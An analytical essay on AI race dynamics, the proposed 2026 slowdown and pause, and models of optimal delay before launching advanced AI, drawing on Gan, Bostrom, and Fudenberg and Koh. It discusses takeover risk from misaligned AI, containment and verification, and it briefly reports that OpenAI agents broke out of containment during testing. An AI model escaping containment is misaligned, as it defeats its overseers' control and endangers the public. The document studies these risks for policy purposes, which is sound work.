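If *a* is 4 percent a month and *g* is one half, that is 2 percent a month. But the firms may still race even when both would gain from restraint. Of these two patterns, only racing can be an equilibrium at a low hazard, and only restraint at a high hazard. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so restraint would be easier if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

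In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and his co-authors found information about rivals dangerous, but in their model teams choose only once, so a team that finds itself in a close race cuts safety and nobody can respond. AI companies can respond to each other over months, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to whether they should let others see how fast they are going.

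A company that has fallen behind may be especially unlikely to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, such a company races until it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency.

### The slowdown proposed in September 2026

The heads of AI companies have described a situation much like the one in these models. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

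On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown anyway. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this on its own.
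2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

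President Trump and China's foreign ministry both rejected the call to slow down. IANS reported in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* that Trump later described AI as a contest that would probably have no second place. Someone who believes that will see any delay as a risk of losing everything, and in Gan's model that perceived risk makes companies race faster.

The proposal also raised a problem under competition law. On 18 September, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A slowdown works best if all the main competitors hold back together, and antitrust law exists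 partly to stop competitors from doing that.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

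Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each company still gains as much from going faster, though the audits could make the companies' work safer. He also tests a much stronger measure, which requires every company to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 percent, partly because the companies respond by putting all their remaining computing power into making AI more capable.

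By early December the companies had carried out part of the first step. Evaluators were working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had committed to the same arrangement. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says evaluators were not getting the full access the companies had promised, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. The second step had produced the voluntary accord but no shared speed limit, though in November Amodei proposed legislation that would include one. For the third step, he could cite a hotline through which the United States and China would report incidents to each other.

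Anthropic had also slowed down somewhat on its own. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors.

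Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic, one of the industry's strongest supporters of a slowdown, has for now accepted less than a quarter of the delay its own leader recommends. Olle Häggström was almost speechless at the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the capability he fears. Six 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

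### Whether the work would move elsewhere

One objection to a pause is that less careful developers would do the work instead. Anthropic made a version of this point in June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). It said that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange than a joint one, but would mainly change who was in the lead.

The same could happen between countries. Amodei supports a slowdown only if it doesn't let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express reported that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft, and stop companies from training models on the outputs of other companies' models without permission.

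These measures answer part of the objection. A leader can wait for about as long as its lead lasts, and anything that slows its rivals lengthens that time. If rivals advance partly by copying the leader, a pause by the leader slows them too. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large, and that China would find it harder to push the frontier forward than to follow. If he is right, this objection is fairly weak against a delay of a few months. It is less clear that the lead would last the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for alignment research.

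Holding a rival back can also make it harder to persuade that rival to join an agreement. A country that is behind has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it there, just as the weaker firm in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy keeps racing. China might be more willing to accept a limit on how capable anyone's systems may be, since it could still catch up to that limit.

### Computing power that accumulates during a pause

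Nora Belrose worried about a sudden restart after a pause because a dollar would by then buy more computing power. If companies keep building data centres during the pause, the amount of computing power they install may grow much faster than the amount a dollar buys.

Gan's model makes it possible to estimate the effect. Computing power doubles every six months, but research speeds up only with its square root, so the same share of computing power produces twice as much research after a year. Without a pause, development takes 18 months. If companies pause for the first 12 months but keep installing chips, they finish at a time *T* given by

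2^(*T*/12) − 2 = 2^(18/12) − 1.

*T* is about 23.2 months. The one-year pause has delayed the most dangerous systems by only about five months, and companies now complete development in 11 months instead of 18.

If the pause begins after 15 months, when capability is about halfway, it delays the end of development by more than ten months. But the second half of development then takes about a month and a half instead of three months, and most of the danger in Gan's scenario occurs during that half.

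This is a good objection to a pause that ends with no limit on speed, but a weaker one to delay in general, because safety research can continue throughout the pause. Companies could also return to full speed gradually, or governments could limit how fast capability grows after a pause. If chipmakers stopped producing training chips, as researchers proposed in October, there would be much less unused computing power.

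A slowdown avoids the sudden restart, but growing computing power also weakens its effect. If companies in Gan's model halve the share of computing power that goes to capability research, development takes 22.1 months instead of 18. A limit on that share would have to tighten as companies bought more chips.

### Waiting alone and waiting together

A company that waits alone can still make its own next model safer and show that restraint is possible. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. But a practice is easier to copy when companies give up little by adopting it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost",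 without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

In Gan's model, if one company adopts the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that pace. But in *Racing to Ruin*, one firm's decision to stop can lead the other to stop, provided the other sees it quickly and the danger is already high. This supports Geoffrey Irving's idea that one company could pause, then resume work if its rivals don't follow. The company would lose little by trying, and it would learn from their response whether they were prepared to wait.

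Waiting together requires the main developers to take part and prove they have slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic suggested agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. An AI agreement could be harder to verify than one on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one serving customers.

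Verification therefore has to cover models that companies have not released. Inspectors need to know how much computing power goes into capability research, and whether a company is already using its newest model to build the next one. Someone with access to Anthropic's internal records could tell whether it had waited 14 days, but outsiders could not tell from its products.

Inspectors also have to find violations quickly, so annual inspections would be almost useless. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a company that breaks an agreement undetected can increase that length by about 21 percent in one month and more than triple it in six.

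Evaluators also need to be able to tell others what they find. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави* that Amodei wanted them to publish their main conclusions without the company's editorial control. If a company can keep evidence of a violation secret, evaluations give its rivals no more reason to trust it.

A shared measure of progress would also help by making it easier to say what an agreement forbids. OpenAI has proposed basing safety thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has promised to publish its own progress. But published scores would not provide any information about a model that a company is hiding.

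Gan describes an alternative to a speed limit that would remove the reason to race. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and in his model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would be tempted to withhold their best findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. Publishing everything would also make it harder to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading.

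Amodei distinguishes several levels of cooperation between countries. Governments could ban clearly dangerous uses of AI, test models jointly before release, or limit how fast AI may improve itself. He considers a broad slowdown or pause the hardest to achieve and unlikely soon, because compliance would be difficult to verify and one side might cheat. The easier agreements would provide less time, but they would let governments find out whether they can check on each other before they commit to more.

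Amodei has since called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still consider it undesirable if every relevant country and company took part. Better verification could make a joint pause feasible, but the companies might still not want one.

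## How long to wait, and at what stage

Developers who all agreed to wait would still have to decide how long. The usual rule is to keep waiting as long as another month of delay is expected to do more good than harm. People who apply this rule to advanced AI reach answers ranging from launching at once to waiting for decades, because they disagree about how much good and harm a month of delay would do.

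### When more thought stops being worth it

Suppose that a team has to make one bet. It wins an amount *M* if its judgement is right and loses *M* if it is wrong. At first its judgement is no better than a coin toss, but with study its chance of being right rises towards 95 percent:

*p*(*t*) = 0.95 − 0.45e^(−*kt*).

Here *k* is the learning rate. If the team needs ten years to do half of all the learning it will ever do, *k* is ln 2 / 10, or about 0.07. Meanwhile the rest of the economy grows at a rate *r*, and winnings that arrive later miss that growth. The expected value of betting after *t* years is therefore proportional to

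*M*(1 − e^(−*kt*))e^(−*rt*).

The team should stop studying when another year would raise the first bracket by a smaller percentage than the growth it would miss. That happens at

*t* = ln(1 + *k*/*r*)/*k*.

The best length of time to study is about 9 years at 8 percent growth, about 3 years at 30 percent, and about 1 year at 100 percent. If growth starts at 8 percent and accelerates towards infinity over 22 years, the best length is 6.77 years, by which time growth has reached nearly 12 percent.

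The stake *M* doesn't appear in the formula because a larger stake increases the value of a better judgement and the loss from each year of missed growth in the same proportion.

They stop cancelling if the cost of thinking is fixed. Suppose nothing is growing and the team's only cost is giving up a salary of $50,000 a year. It should then study for about 3 years if the stake is $1 million, about 36 years if the stake is $10 million, and not at all if the stake is under about $800,000.

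The best length of study also depends on how large the loss from being wrong is relative to the gain from being right. If the loss is three times the gain, the best length at 30 percent growth rises from 3 years to almost 15. These figures assume an even starting chance of being right, and a higher chance shortens the study. A team that starts with a 70 percent chance should study for about six months at 8 percent growth, instead of 9 years, and should bet immediately at 30 percent.

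So enormous stakes are a weaker argument for a long delay than they seem if the benefits of going ahead are enormous too. They are a much better argument for spending more on research. At 30 percent growth, doubling the learning rate shortens the best delay only slightly, to 2.7 years, but raises the team's chance of betting correctly from 58 to 64 percent.

### If waiting costs lives

Bostrom applies the same rule to superintelligent AI, but counts deaths instead of missed growth as the loss from waiting. He prefers his comparison with heart surgery to the common one with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

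He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. As in the earlier example, a successful launch gives people 1,400 more years of life instead of 40, so launching is worth any risk of immediate death below about 97 percent. The 1,400 years come from assuming that everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

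Few people think the choice is now or never, so Bostrom then lets safety research lower the risk over time. Write *P* for the risk at launch, *P*₀ for its value today and *d* for the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Someone who launches after *t* years can expect to live for

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *P*₀e^(−*dt*))/*m*₁

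more years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400. The best launch date is

*t* = (1/*d*) ln[*P*₀(*m*₀ + *d*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately, if that comes out negative.

A simple approximation is that waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in risk, divided by the chance of success, is greater than the yearly death rate. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, which is a continuous rate of about 0.105. The yearly fall is then 0.021, and dividing it by the 0.8 chance of success gives 0.026. This is slightly above the death rate of 0.025, so waiting is only just worthwhile. Bostrom's full formula, which also counts the years people live while they wait, gives a wait of 8 months.

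| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait from 5 percent | Wait from 20 percent | Wait from 50 percent | Wait from 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

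(Anyone using Bostrom's own table should know that it contains a misprint. For a risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, it gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

The waits are short when research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, and often when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The second column, which follows from his formula, is more troubling because it shows that if research lowers the risk by only 1 percent a year, the best policy is to launch at a risk of 69 percent. Most people would take such slow progress as a reason to look for another way to build AI, or not to build it, but the model leaves out the first option and assumes that everyone dies under the second.

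### The death rate in the model is too high

The short waits also depend on the assumption that 1 in 40 people die each year, which would mean about 560,000 deaths a day. The actual figure is 170,000 a day, or about 0.75 percent of the population a year. People have 40 years left on average, but far fewer than 1 in 40 will die this year because deaths are concentrated among the old.

The harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, so the lower rate is the right one to use. At 0.75 percent, the two sides of the approximate rule are 0.026 and 0.0075, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about ten years instead of 8 months, even after allowing for the ageing of people now alive. This changes the basic model's main practical lesson, even without counting people not yet born.

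The best launch date is only slightly better than the dates around it. With all of Bostrom's original numbers, launching after eight months gives a life expectancy of about 1,121 years, and launching after five years gives about 1,094. The longer wait reduces life expectancy by 2 percent but lowers the risk of extinction from 19 to 12 percent. A commenter on Bostrom's paper calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations should wait 11 years. By then the risk is about 6 percent.

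Damon Binder's 2021 model shows that the answer changes even more if only extinction counts. The rule has the same form, but the downside of waiting is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1 percent and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, the best policy is to launch when the risk from AI is just under 1 percent. If that risk starts at 20 percent, this means waiting 29 years.

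### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. The table shows how this affects the best wait when the risk falls by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Wait from 20 percent | Wait from 50 percent | Wait from 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3 percent a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
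| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year of life is worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A better life after the launch shortens the best wait, but only up to a point. Once that life is good enough, further improvement hardly changes how long to wait, because the main concern is then surviving until it begins.

The last row describes a cautious person, but the caution makes little difference. At the best date, this person still accepts a risk of 18 to 21 percent, depending on the initial risk. If research halved the risk every year, the same person would wait until it fell to about 4 percent. The speed of research therefore affects the final risk much more than the person's caution does.

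### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the work. He expects progress to slow again as they solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year from then on. Nearly half of the risk is gone after the first 1.3 years. If research before AGI exists lowered the risk by 5 percent a year, five years of it would remove less than a quarter.

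In Bostrom's model, if AGI already existed, the best pause before full deployment would be 3.6 months for a 5 percent risk, 1.3 years for a risk of 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. Each pause ends exactly when the assumed rate of research drops, so the lengths come largely from the schedule Bostrom chose, and nobody knows what the real schedule would be. The general lesson, that a pause should last as long as research is unusually productive, doesn't depend on his numbers.

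Bostrom also considers the case where people can choose how quickly to reach AGI. If it would normally take five years and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch still comes 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

With the actual death rate, the 1.3-year pause is still about right for a 20 percent risk, because research has become so slow by then. For a 50 percent risk, it would be worth continuing the pause through the five slower years. The advice to hurry towards AGI is much less reliable, because it assumes that people can rush without making the system more dangerous and that nothing goes wrong before launch.

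In another version, developers don't know how dangerous the system is and test it as they work. They can't fix the best launch date in advance because it depends on the test results. Their policy is to launch early if the tests keep going well and to continue working if the tests go badly. Testing made the average wait about a year longer in one of Bostrom's scenarios and two years shorter in another, and both changes were improvements.

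### Objections to counting only existing people

Most of the criticism on LessWrong was about the people the model leaves out. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that it also leaves out much of what existing people want. Many of them want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and a calculation of their own years of life includes neither wish.

Bostrom replied that concern for relatives gives people reasons both to wait and to hurry, since those who want their children to be safe also want their parents to live long enough to benefit. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis, which he had put off. That is a large omission, because extinction would completely defeat the wish to leave descendants, while a few years' delay would hardly affect it.

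Another critic, habryka, argued that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out. Bostrom answered that governments also give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, and that philosophers often study one moral view at a time. He did this for the opposite view in earlier papers. This is a good defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't make the results a guide to policy, and Bostrom says they don't support any particular policy by themselves.

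Other readers asked why the model compares AI only with ordinary ageing, when medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in such medicine would make it best to wait longer. For example, if people became confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AI. His paper treats this as a variation and doesn't assign it a probability in the main results.

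### Promising safety and speed together

Bostrom assumes that everyone knows how quickly research lowers the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. The regulator promises a *risk ceiling*, which limits the chance of catastrophe per month, and a *development deadline*, which limits how many months late each level of capability may arrive. The deadline is there because a rival could overtake a developer that waited too long.

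The model draws on four options from the AI Futures Project:

- Stop improving the most capable models for a time and use all computing power to serve customers.
- Reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
- Let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those from nine months earlier.
- Cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, at 1 percent a month for example, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

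Under any of the first three options, a regulator knows roughly how long the delay will be but not how much safer it will make people, while a cap limits the risk but not the delay. Gan sets each option so that it causes about a year's delay if safety research is as productive as expected. If the research turns out to be half as productive, the cap causes 25 months of delay. If the research achieves nothing, reserving computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and restricting companies to older models raises it by about 17. In that case, slower development only prolongs people's exposure to dangerous models, which is the problem of state hazard.

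To see whether a regulator can keep both promises, write *S* for the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's model, it multiplies the danger from every later model by

e^(−*S*),

so each addition of ln 2, or about 0.69, halves the danger. In his main scenario, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge, and the ceiling for the whole industry is 0.0492. Meeting the ceiling takes a 57-fold reduction:

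*S* ≥ ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05,

which is nearly six halvings. If a developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 months.

Development takes 18 months at full speed and may run a year late, so 30 months are available. But if research is less than about 57 percent as productive as expected, even spending all 30 months on research would not be enough. The regulator would have to give up one of the promises or find a safer kind of AI.

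The developer also has to build the model in those 30 months. Gan's solution is to do only safety research for the first year, after which the developer has four times as much computing power. It can then follow its original development path at the original speed, one year late, using 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent and leaving the rest for safety research.

This plan keeps both promises as long as research is at least 69 percent as productive as expected. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. If research is as productive as expected, the probability falls to 2 percent. In exchange, the plan loses the 13 percent of five years' services mentioned earlier and provides none in the first 30 months. A company seems unlikely to accept this unless its rivals have to do the same.

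The ceiling alone limits the risk less than it seems to. It is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, but if all three stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk should also cap it directly.

### How much of this is judgement

Gan takes the 18 months of development, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the number of companies, and the estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up from the AI Futures Project. These inputs are judgements, and other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

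The most important number is the productivity of safety research, which Gan derives from two judgements. The AI Futures Project thinks that strict assessment of each company's risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that improvement as the result of a 12-month pause and calculates that a month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger to achieve it.

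If the same pause lowered the chance only to 60 percent, a month of research would remove about 3.6 percent. Meeting the same ceiling would then take more than 31 months of safety research using all available computing power, and no plan could fulfill both promises. A 20-point difference between two guesses can therefore determine whether the policy is feasible.

Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models protects people equally well from later ones. If half of that knowledge stopped applying as capability grew, learning first would work only if research were more productive than expected. A regulator would therefore benefit greatly from direct evidence of how productive safety research is and how well its findings transfer between models.

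### Pausing early or late

In Gan's scenario, the best time for a year-long pause is at the very beginning, but Bostrom wants developers to hurry, then pause near the end. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the beginning. Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, only 18 months before it surpasses top human experts at almost everything. Bostrom is mostly arguing against delay in the years before AGI, so a pause that Gan considers early may not be very early for Bostrom.

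The rest of the disagreement is about danger before the launch. Gan values a month's pause at

*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the share of later danger that a month of research removes, *A* is the total hazard still ahead and *w* is the monthly hazard from the current model. At the beginning this is about 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. It falls as development continues, because less danger lies ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous to keep. After about 16 of the 18 months, it is negative.

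Stronger models might make later research more productive. If they tripled its productivity, and half of the early knowledge were lost along the way, the best pause in Gan's model would start after nine months. But pausing then instead of at the beginning would lower the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30 percent to 27 percent.

Bostrom's late pause looks better because he assumes the system can't hurt anyone until its developers launch it. In his figures, if the initial risk is 20 percent, the first month of fast research lowers it by about 2 percentage points. Pausing for that month is worthwhile only if the chance that the system causes the same catastrophe from the laboratory is below about 2 percent per month. When research slows after the first 0.3 years, that limit drops to about 0.3 percent.

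Developers can't assume such safety. The OpenAI agents that broke out in the summer of 2026 did so during testing. A developer that plans to pause late should therefore be much more confident in its containment than companies can be today.

A late pause is also hard to time. Assuming the more productive late research and a fairly loose ceiling of 0.15 a month, Gan finds that a year-long pause lets the developer keep both promises only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, researchers can't learn enough in a year, and if it starts later, the developer has already exceeded the ceiling. Developers who can't measure capability precisely could easily miss this ten-week window.

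Bostrom makes a political argument for delaying a pause, though. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. This is a good reason not to pause before researchers have models worth studying, but they have such models now. The evidence favours a pause that starts when models can help with safety research and developers can still reliably contain them. If developers aren't sure whether that stage has passed, an early pause is the safer mistake, because a late one may begin after they have lost control of their models.

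### When to stop waiting

A delay can continue long after it has stopped being useful. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who stands beside cold water and keeps deciding to go in a minute later. If the people in charge change over time and are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but not if a single company or international body controlled the timing. The problem is smaller when a leading company pauses alone, because its pause ends when a rival catches up.

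The marginal rule also gives a test for renewing a delay. Let *c* be the cost of waiting another six months, as a share of what a successful launch is worth. If the present risk is *P*, another six months is worthwhile when research is likely to lower the risk by more than

*c*(1 − *P*).

If the only cost is the deaths of people now alive, *c* is about 0.375 percent, or 1.25 percent with Bostrom's higher death rate.

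| Risk now | Share of it that six more months must remove at the actual death rate | Share at Bostrom's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.4 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 20 percent | 1.5 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.4 percent | 11 percent |
| 5 percent | 7 percent | 24 percent |
| 1 percent | 37 percent | More than all of it |

*c* should also include other costs, such as the danger from models already in use. Someone who also cares about future generations should use a smaller *c*. People will disagree about the right figure, so they should settle it before the delay begins, when nobody knows which answer it will lead to.

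The same reasoning limits the total length of a delay. Even if research eventually removed all of the risk, a wait of more than

ln[1/(1 − *P*)]/*C*

years would do more harm than launching at once, where *C* is the cost of waiting per year. For a risk of 10 percent, that is about 14 years at the actual death rate and 4 years at Bostrom's. If a proposed delay could run longer than this, its supporters need to explain what else they are counting.

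A developer can end a delay by abandoning a design instead of launching it. If research has stopped lowering the risk and the risk is still 30 percent, more waiting is useless, but launching may be a terrible idea, and the developer should look for a different design. The people in charge therefore have to decide separately whether a launch is acceptable now and whether another six months would improve the design enough to justify the wait.

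A workable rule could look like this:

1. Before the delay starts, the regulator publishes the highest risk it would accept, its estimate of the present risk and the cost it assigns to waiting.
2. The delay lasts six months and then ends unless the regulator renews it.
3. The regulator renews it only if outside evaluators find that the last six months of research lowered the risk, and expect the next six to lower it by more than the required amount.
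4. If the delay ends with the risk below the published limit, the developer may go ahead. If the risk is still above the limit, the developer must drop the design, and any new design needs a new decision.

A productive research programme can go six months without measurable progress, so the regulator might allow one renewal without it, but not two in a row. If such a programme has a 30 percent chance of showing no progress in any six-month period, it has only a 9 percent chance of showing none in two consecutive periods, provided the periods are independent.

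The main difficulty is measuring the improvement. At a risk of 20 percent, the required improvement is only 0.3 percentage points, which no existing test could detect. While the risk is high, then, evaluators would in practice use tests the researchers haven't seen to judge whether research is making any clear progress on failures that matter. The exact threshold becomes useful only when the risk is low, because the research then has to remove a large share of the remaining risk. The rule lets a regulator respond to evidence, but the regulator still has to find evaluators who gain nothing from either a launch or another six months of research funding.
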